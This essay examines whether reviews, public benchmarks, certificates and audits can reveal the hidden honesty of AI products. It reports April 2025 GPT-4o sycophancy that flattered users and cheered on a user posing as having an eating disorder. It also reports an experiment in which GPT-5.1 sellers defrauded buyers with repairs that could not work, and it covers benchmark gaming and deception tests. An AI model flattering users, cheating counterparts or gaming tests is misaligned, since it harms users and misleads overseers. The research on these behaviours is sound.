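In *Reputation Failure*, Arbel (2019) discusses the public-good problem that Ely raised. Reviews take time to write and mostly benefit strangers, so the people who write them have private reasons for doing so. Arbel identifies three distortions that result.

- Reputation is sluggish, because few customers bother to share what they know.
- It "regresses to the extreme", because delighted and furious customers write reviews while those with middling experiences seldom do. Ratings on Amazon bunch at the top and bottom of the scale, but people who rate products in a laboratory produce a very different spread.
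- It has an integrity bias, because some reviewers misstate their experience for money or to look good. Estimates of the share of fake reviews run from 10% to 30%. In 2013 Samsung had to pay a fine of $340,000 for buying praise for its own products and criticism of its competitors'.

One study that Arbel cites compared online ratings with the scores of *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. The average correlation was only 0.18, and 34% of the correlations were negative. Some of the gap may reflect things customers care about that the magazine does not test, rather than error. Still, in a 2016 survey, 82% of American adults said they read reviews at least sometimes before buying something new.

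Unhappy customers may also leave without saying anything. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found in 2015 that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) builds on this result. Suppose that two sellers each make 1,000 sales, and that 60% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 20% of dissatisfied ones do. A seller that pleases 90% of its buyers then gets 540 good ratings and 20 bad ones, a score of about 96%. A seller that pleases 70% gets 420 good and 60 bad, a score of about 88%. A 20-point difference in the share of satisfied buyers therefore produces only a 9-point difference in scores. The marketplace can correct for some of this because it knows how many buyers left no rating, but a shopper who sees only the score cannot.

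Two-way ratings make matters worse by giving people a reason to be polite. Arbel describes how eBay buyers gave sellers undeserved praise because they hoped for praise in return or feared retaliation. Saeedi observed that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after eBay stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers who complained. The upward drift of ratings is usually called reputation inflation, which is also the title of a 2022 paper by Filippas, Horton and Golden. Once nearly everybody gives five stars, four stars looks like a complaint, so customers who were merely content give five as well. Arbel also cites a study in which a property's Airbnb rating explained only 17% of the variation in its TripAdvisor rating.

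The accountancy firm has its own reasons to stay silent. If it spends a day checking its AI assistant's answers and finds invented tax rules, a public review would help competing firms choose a better assistant, and its own clients could learn that some of the advice they received may have been wrong.

### How far AI products resemble restaurants and eBay sellers

Ratings worked on eBay and Yelp because customers could see most of the defects. A diner knows whether the soup was cold, but the accountancy firm's staff see every refusal and catch few of the false answers. Suppose they give a thumbs-down to each refusal and each false answer they catch, and a thumbs-up to everything else. If they catch one false answer in ten, the guesser gets 9 thumbs-down per 1,000 questions and the abstainer gets 91. The guesser then has an approval rating of 99% and the abstainer 91%, even though the guesser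 is less honest. If the staff mind a refusal half as much as a false answer, the abstainer gets the better rating only when they catch more than 56% of the false answers.

Reviews could work even if only a few customers are competent to check the answers. If a vendor has 100,000 business customers and one in a thousand checks carefully, 100 firms know how good the answers are, and a few detailed reviews from them could outweigh thousands of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The checkers would have to publish what they found, and other buyers would have to recognise who had checked. Buyers might do better to pay professional testers, who can earn a living from the work. Even careful checkers would need a great many uses to find a rare fault.

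Reviews are also more useful when many people buy much the same thing. Most diners at a restaurant order from the same menu, so a hundred reviews are a fair sample of what the next diner will get. A language model has far more users than any restaurant, but they use it for very different things. Accountants can learn little about a model's tax advice from the praise of programmers, who can run its code and see whether it works. Reviews of a narrow product, such as an assistant that only handles tax questions, would be more useful because its users would share the same needs, but there would be far fewer reviews.

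Finally, eBay's ratings stay with a seller's account, and a new account starts with none. The name of a well-known AI product is at least as stable, but the product itself changes. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. A six-month-old review could therefore describe a different product.

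### The flattering update to GPT-4o

One of those updates gave the clearest example so far of public complaint correcting an AI product. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In a short statement that month, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

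OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release because of the favourable user results.

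The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, but users noticed and complained. When one person posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT celebrated the hunger, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. On 30 April, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem.

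Optimists can fairly point out that OpenAI withdrew a faulty product within five days of starting to release it, without an order from any regulator. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so if only one in 100,000 complained publicly, that would be 5,000 complaints. OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. Customers cannot judge some of these qualities for themselves, so embarrassment over a visible fault may have led to better checks on less visible ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the company keeps its promise.

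The same events support the sceptics' worry about rewarding surface behaviour. Users' ratings helped to cause the fault, and users in the trial then preferred the faulty version. Expert testers sensed a problem, but OpenAI overruled them. Public complaint worked because the flattery was so exaggerated that anyone could recognise it in a screenshot. Milder flattery, or flattery confined to one subject such as tax returns, might have lasted much longer. OpenAI mentions no loss of customers in either of its accounts of the episode, so this is better evidence that a developer will respond to bad publicity than that buyers will leave.

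### Language models as buyers and sellers

Cowen and Tabarrok hoped that AI systems would one day inspect goods for buyers. An AI buyer might also keep better track of which sellers had cheated it. Erlei and Meub (2026) tried something close to this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using the same kind of credence market that Dulleck and colleagues had tested with human volunteers.

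Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and lasted 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be large or small, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap repair cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems. An expensive one cost $6 and fixed either kind. A successful repair was worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed away got $1.60. Sellers were anonymous in half of the markets, while in the other half buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, so a seller could build a reputation with each buyer.

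Reputation harmed buyers when Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise their own earnings. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers together made $160 from anonymous sellers and $55 from recognisable ones. They would have made $102 by never buying anything. When the sellers had no instructions about their goals, buyers did better with recognisable sellers, making $184 from them and $103 from anonymous ones.

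The instructions given to sellers affected their honesty far more than reputation did. The table shows the share of large problems for which sellers chose the cheap repair, which could not work, when the rules allowed it.

| Sellers | Anonymous | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, no instructions about goals | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
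| GPT-5.1, told to maximise joint earnings | 6% | 3% |
| Human volunteers (Dulleck and colleagues) | 73% | 64% |

Erlei and Meub attribute the weak effect of reputation to buyers paying attention mainly to price. Buyers did not work out which repair a seller's prices gave it an incentive to choose, and once prices had fallen far enough, they kept buying from sellers that had cheated them.

The experiment was a hard test for reputation because everybody knew that the game would end after round 16. In theory, a selfish seller then has no reason to protect its reputation in the last round, and therefore none in any earlier round. Buyers also knew only their own history with each seller and could not warn one another, so the results are weak evidence about public reviews. The results also come from a single model, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The buyers' mistakes did not come from misunderstanding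 the rules, since GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions correctly before trading began.

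## The case from independent testing and public ratings

A professional tester can check a model once, so that customers do not each have to check it themselves. The accountancy firm does not have time to check all its assistant's answers and has little reason to publish what it finds. A testing company can put thousands of questions with known answers to every leading model and publish the scores for all buyers to use. It gains nothing by withholding them.

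### From hidden quality to a public number

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a factual test built to expose guessing. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with taxation among the sub-topics. The company publishes each model's accuracy, its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions it did not get right) and a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. Buyers need more than the hallucination rate, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero.

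Leading models differed widely in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the October rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. If the accountancy firm's 100 hard questions a month were like the ones these models fail in the test, Argon would invent about 4 answers a month and GPT-6.2 Astra about 59.

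Small gaps between models are less reliable than large ones. Argon's rate on the test fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only went from 51% to 50%. If a change of questions can move a model's rate by 11 points, the gap between Argon and Carbon may not reflect a real difference, but the gap between either of them and GPT-6 Astra probably does.

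A buyer who looks only at the net score can miss how much a model guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43 on the September version. Out of every 100 questions, Argon got 50 right and 7 or 8 wrong, while GPT-6 Astra got 63 right and about 19 wrong. The scores are almost equal because the formula adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer does the buyer more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good, Argon is the better choice. If it does five times as much harm, which seems modest for tax advice, Argon scores about 13 and GPT-6 Astra about −31.

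Broader rankings depend even more on the tester's choices. Artificial Analysis also combines several tests into an "Intelligence Index". In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on it at 53 points each. In late October, Artificial Analysis released a new version with two new tests and three upgraded ones, on which Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra about 57. A buyer who relied on the index to choose between them would have changed her mind because the tests were different.

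Developers might also train their models to do well on the test itself. Artificial Analysis can check for this because it published 600 of its original questions and kept the rest private. Models drilled on the published questions should do better on those than on the private ones, but across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that they did 0.2 points worse on average. This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers, though a developer could still train a model to decline trivia questions and neglect its honesty elsewhere.

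Some developers have improved greatly since the test began. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at under 30%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed over three times as often. Within a year Google had the two lowest rates. Optimists would expect this, because a tester that makes guessing visible gives developers with bad scores a reason to improve them. But the models may have improved for other reasons, and OpenAI's rate rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with its successor.

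### Grading real work by hand

Most of the work people buy AI systems for is harder to grade than factual questions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, therefore tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The graders applied the standards that Epoch uses for its employees. They know this work well enough to spot a report that looks finished but is not, which an ordinary customer often cannot do.

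Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so even first place on that index did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

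Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can mislead because their makers tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them. Epoch also reviews other people's benchmarks. In October it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four more.

Hand grading is slow and expensive, so testers can rarely do it for every model and every trade. Eleven tasks are also a small sample, and they come from a research group rather than an accountancy firm. Testers must also assume that a model behaves the same way for them as for customers, which may not hold for more capable systems.

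### What an imperfect badge is worth

Any affordable test will let some bad products through, but the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues shows how much a rating can still help buyers. The researchers recruited 330 people online and had each make 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

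Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the "lemons", 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and nobody told the participants which. The systems on offer changed after every decision, so no one could find a good one and stay with it.

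Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy badge, similar to the seals that some certifiers award based on tests. Every good system had a high-accuracy badge, but so did a third of the lemons, which represented products that do well on benchmarks and badly in new situations. A low rating therefore proved that a system was a lemon, but a high rating did not prove that it was good. A final group also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which removed the doubt. That group had 30 members and faced nine lemons, while the other six groups had 50 members each.

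These figures imply how often a participant should expect to be right:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Deciding alone | Picking any system | Picking one with a high badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 55% | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, a sensible person should avoid AI altogether if there is no badge, and use a highly rated system if there is one. With nine lemons, three out of four highly rated systems are still lemons, so she should decide for herself with or without the badge.

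With or without the badge, people handed AI about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. But the badge greatly improved their choice of system. Without labels, they picked lemons about as often as if they had chosen at random. With the badge, they earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six, or roughly one extra right answer in ten. The badge almost offset the doubling from three lemons to six. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, which could easily be luck.

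In the market with nine lemons, full information was worth 91 coins per ten decisions, or three extra right answers. These participants delegated only 58% of their decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They lost an average of 147 coins each by not always delegating, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned if they had. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

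The results from the groups without labels weaken the case that buyers will learn from experience. These groups found out after every decision whether the answer was right, which the accountancy firm seldom does. After 30 rounds they still overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. They adjusted their use of AI in the right direction, but by much too little.

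The badge's value depended on enough lemons failing the test. In the market with six lemons, the badge stops being worth following once more than about 58% of them carry it. Vendors of bad products have a reason to train those products for the test, so that share could rise over time in a real market. The experiment had no human sellers and its prices never changed, so it can't show whether the share would rise or whether a badge would keep vendors of good products from leaving the market.

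### What outside assessors may see

A public tester can examine only the model a developer offers to customers. To judge how a developer trains, tests and guards its systems, an outsider needs information the company keeps confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

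Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at those two levels.

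Buyers therefore can't assume that the assessors of an "independently assessed" system could have caught a developer that set out to mislead them. Deep access would cover the model's internal workings, the training process, computing use, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Developers have legitimate reasons to protect some of this, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on site under strict confidentiality. They also want audit findings to expire when the system changes, because a correct finding can become misleading within days.

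Several of the 2026 paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, because they assess AI systems or insure against their failures. The developers have the opposite interest, and they have been writing their own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a report on third-party assessment in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One of the principles gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

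OpenAI went further that November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms cover on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing what the task intended), and will report to the public as well as to OpenAI. No customer could perform this check on hidden quality, though it concerns OpenAI's tests more than the conduct of any one product.

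OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment.

Altman's promise gives some support to optimists about market remedies. According to Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, Altman made it in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, which looks like rivals competing to seem trustworthy. But OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord, so competition doesn't fully explain it.

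### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

An assessor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. If buyers paid instead, each would be tempted to let the others cover the cost, because published results are a public good of the kind Ely described. A third option is to collect the money centrally and have someone other than the developer choose the assessor.

Economists have tested whether changing how pollution auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission yearly audits of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed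 fee from a central pool. They also had other engineers repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they inspected later polluted less. That last result matters most for AI because it suggests that honest ratings can improve the product as well as inform people about it.

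The result is hard to apply to AI. The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The plants also faced a regulator with the power to punish them, and anyone with the right instrument could remeasure the smoke from their chimneys. An AI developer usually risks only its customers' disapproval, and assessors have no agreed instrument for measuring deception.

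Brundage and colleagues want to apply parts of this remedy to AI auditing. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and to work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that leave auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, could withdraw the accreditation of auditors that do poor work. It would serve a similar purpose to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

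Public testers need scrutiny too. A week before Artificial Analysis published its November ranking, it launched a new benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it rates. The ranking still placed OpenAI's new model above Google's best, but a buyer would want to know about the partnership.

### Do ratings change what people buy?

No study seems to show that independent ratings have affected purchases of AI systems, but evidence from other markets is encouraging. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led diners to choose cleaner restaurants and led kitchens to improve, and published ratings changed which health insurance plans people chose. They add that most such evidence comes from experience goods that are comparatively simple to regulate. Public report cards in healthcare also led some providers to select patients based partly on how they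 would affect the score.

Menlo Ventures reported that companies moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the leading model, which suggests that some buyers follow capability rankings, but this is not evidence that they follow honesty rankings. When GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, it ranked second on the Intelligence Index and had a published hallucination rate of 59%. A buyer who read only the headline would have seen the ranking but not the hallucination rate.

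Researchers could test whether customers follow ratings of AI models much as Luca tested Yelp stars. When a tester revises its index, some models rise and others fall although the models have not changed. If customers follow the ratings, spending should shift towards the models that rose. Anyone with monthly usage data from a company that routes requests to many models could check whether this happened after the October revision.

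## The case from certificates and trust marks

A vendor that wants a certificate applies for it, usually pays, and displays a seal if its product passes, whereas public testers publish scores whether or not the vendor approves. Certificates could suit the many small firms that build applications on other companies' models, since public testers are unlikely to rank all of those applications. However, vendors of bad products also have a reason to apply.

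### When a seal separates good sellers from bad ones

In the accountancy example, the firm would pay $40 per user a month for a product known to abstain and $15 for one known to guess. These cost $30 and $10 to supply, respectively. If a certifier starts selling an honesty seal and buyers believe in it, a sealed product sells for $40 and an unsealed one for $15.

If the seal costs $3 per user and requires nothing else, the guesser's vendor buys it, because it earns $27 with the seal and $5 without. Soon every product has a seal, so the firm again cannot tell them apart and will pay at most $27.50. The abstainer's vendor now has to cover $33 in costs, so it is worse off than before the seal existed.

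The seal works if it costs a bad seller more than a good one. Suppose the certifier makes vendors investigate and explain every false answer, which costs the abstainer's vendor $3 per user. The guesser gives nine times as many false answers, so its vendor would spend $27. The guesser's vendor would earn $3 with the seal and $5 without it, so it doesn't apply. The abstainer's vendor applies and earns $7. The firm can trust the seal even though the certifier never rejected anyone.

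A seal can also rest on a test meant to screen out bad products, and it can work even if many of them pass. Suppose half the products are abstainers, all of them pass, and the seal is free. The firm will then pay enough to keep the abstainer's vendor in business as long as no more than two thirds of the guessers pass. If applicants pay a $3 fee whether or not they pass, that limit drops to about 39%, but the fee also deters vendors from entering guessers with less than a 12% chance of passing.

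### Why sellers might reveal their quality unprompted

Economists once theorized that nobody would need to force sellers to disclose anything. In their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) call this the "unraveling result" and trace it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose five vendors sell assistants worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 a month to buyers. Each vendor knows what its own product is worth and can prove it for free. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average, $30. The best vendor therefore publishes its proof and charges $50. The average of the other four is now $25, so the $40 vendor publishes too, and then the $30 vendor and the $20 vendor. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that its product is worth $10.

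Now suppose proof costs $12. The two best vendors still publish, but the $30 vendor would gain only $10 by distinguishing itself from the two below it, so it doesn't publish. Buyers pay $20 for any of the three unproven products.

Dranove and Jin list several other reasons why disclosure stops short, and most of them apply to AI.

- Buyers may not notice silence or may read it too kindly. Restaurants seldom displayed their hygiene reports until the law made them, and patients may assume that their own hospital is above average.
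- Sellers may not know their own quality. If some vendors have never run an honesty test, a vendor that ran one and hid the result can pass for one of them. Forcing sellers to publish can make this worse, because a drug company that must disclose every study of side effects may run fewer studies.
- Disclosure can hurt a whole industry. Even the makers of less harmful cigarettes did not want to publicise what cigarettes do.
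- Quality has several dimensions, and a seller that has to disclose one may cut back on the others.

Buyers may also not understand a certificate. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models two AI firms, each of which can offer a low-quality model or a better one that is slower and costs more. A firm that sells the better model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users can interpret it. Under some conditions both firms end up selling the low-quality model, even though buyers and sellers together would gain if one firm sold the better model. In the paper's analysis, a standardised certificate helps because more users can understand it.

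### A certifier's reasons to reveal very little

A certifier is also a business, with its own interest in how much it reveals. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing as little as it can.

The five-vendor example shows why. Suppose the certifier gives the same seal to every vendor that pays, and buyers assume that any product without it is the worst, worth $10. A sealed product is worth the average, $30, so each vendor will pay up to $20 for the seal. The certifier collects $100, and buyers learn nothing. If the certifier instead charged one fee and published each product's exact value, its best fee would be $15. Only the three strongest vendors would pay it, and the certifier would collect $45.

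According to Dranove and Jin, competing certifiers reveal more than a monopolist would in some theoretical models, but buyers still have incomplete information unless competition is perfect.

### The websites with a TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, and Microsoft and eBay both displayed one. A seal should raise a sensible buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether they did. To measure trustworthiness, he used data that neither consumers nor TRUSTe had, from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed any programs the site offered and looked for spyware.

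Edelman studied about half a million of the most popular websites and found that 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of those without it. An email address given to one certified site then received 485 emails a week, from the site itself or from others it had shared the address with. Complex sites can fail automated tests in more ways, so Edelman also compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Among these, those with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy.

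TRUSTe had the incentives that Lizzeri's theory would predict. Certified sites paid it up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed themselves. From January 2003 it received 3,416 user complaints and concluded that none required any site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the failure rate helps buyers only if the sites that failed were mostly bad ones, and the required changes may have been small. TRUSTe's better defence is that SiteAdvisor measured things the seal's rules did not cover, such as email volume, but Edelman thinks users took the seal as a general sign of good practice.

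In theory, buyers should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that this did not happen because some users learn slowly or never learn. A certifier that starts with respectable members can live off their reputation for years. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. (He had to assume that sites had not changed their ways in between.)

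The Better Business Bureau's stricter online privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It involved a detailed evaluation, and only 3 of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, though that number is too small to prove much. The strictness also had drawbacks. The programme built up a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

### Restaurant grades and other successes

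The best-known example of a public mark that seemed to improve a product is the restaurant hygiene grade, which Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

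The health result has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader extended the data and pointed out that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so cases would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The finding that inspection scores rose still stands, but inspectors may have become more generous because they knew the scores would now appear in the window.

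The randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat is stronger evidence that honest inspection can improve quality, though it had a regulator's backing. Buyers also seem to respond to selective seals. Elfenbein and co-authors found that eBay's "top rated seller" badge in Britain helped sellers most where few competitors had it, where the market was crowded, and where the seller had a short record. A little-known firm selling an AI tax assistant fits that description much better than OpenAI does.

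### The marks an AI buyer can look for

In late 2026 an AI buyer is likely to come across certificates for two standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. A third arrangement, in which governments approve private verifiers, has so far mostly not been put into practice.

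| | What assessors examine | How often | Who pays | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's policies and processes for AI | Yearly checks during a three-year certificate | The organisation | The certificate continues |
| AIUC-1 | One agent, which the vendor chooses | A yearly audit, with technical tests at least every three months | The vendor | The next scheduled test may be up to three months away |
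| Verifiers under California's SB 813 | The risks of an AI system or model | The law sets no interval | The assessed company may pay, but not by result | The law sets no rule |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should assure the accountancy firm that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks and follows a procedure for handling them. It does not limit how many tax rules the assistant may invent. Because the certificate doesn't cover the model itself, it stays valid when the vendor changes models, but it is little help in choosing between the assistant that guesses and the one that abstains.

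AIUC-1 comes closer to what the firm wants to know. Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, helps the vendor close them, and tests the agent for hallucination, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and other faults by attacking it. Then an outside auditor reviews the evidence. Sigman works for Schellman, one of the auditors. Another auditor, Sensiba, adds that the auditor reads production code and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. Fin, a company with a certified agent, writes in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that tests take place every three months.

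AIUC gave an example of such a test in its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The risk is that an agent issues an unauthorized refund. The vendor must show that it limits which tools the agent can use and how much money the agent can move. The tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. This is much better evidence than a policy document, but it covers only the attacks that testers think of.

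Sigman's account does not include a failure rate. AIUC helps applicants fix their products before the test, so perhaps nearly all of them eventually pass. The process could then make agents safer, but it would only help buyers distinguish certified agents from those whose vendors never applied. TRUSTe also said it made every site change something, so buyers need to know how large the changes are.

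*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, raises more concerns about AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, than about its tests. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. AIUC's founders respond that they would lose money by insuring a bad agent. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit and which tools and data to include. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results.

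The model matters because a vendor can replace it overnight. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model version, new instructions or new tools should prompt an institution to reassess the affected parts of a system. The advice was for banks and other financial firms, and AIUC did not present it as a condition of its own certificate. If a vendor switches models the day after a quarterly test, its customers could use an untested agent for three months under a valid certificate.

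### Government-approved verifiers

In the third arrangement, a government oversees private certifiers, which is meant to keep them honest. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the state sets the results it wants and licensed private organisations compete to check that companies achieve them. Fathom, a non-profit group, promotes a version that uses "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which AI companies would volunteer for verification in return for a trusted seal, legal clarity and easier access to insurance. Fathom would make verification compulsory only for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system.

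Several American states acted in 2026.

- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving IVOs. No company has to hire one, and a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering audits.
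- **Connecticut.** Governor Ned Lamont signed Public Act 26-15, as the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) announced on 2 June. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a pilot in which up to five organisations check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.
- **Virginia.** HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.
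- **Illinois.** SB 315 goes furthest, because it makes frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year. They must also publish a transparency report before they release a new or modified model, as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. None of the other three laws ties a fresh check to a change of model.

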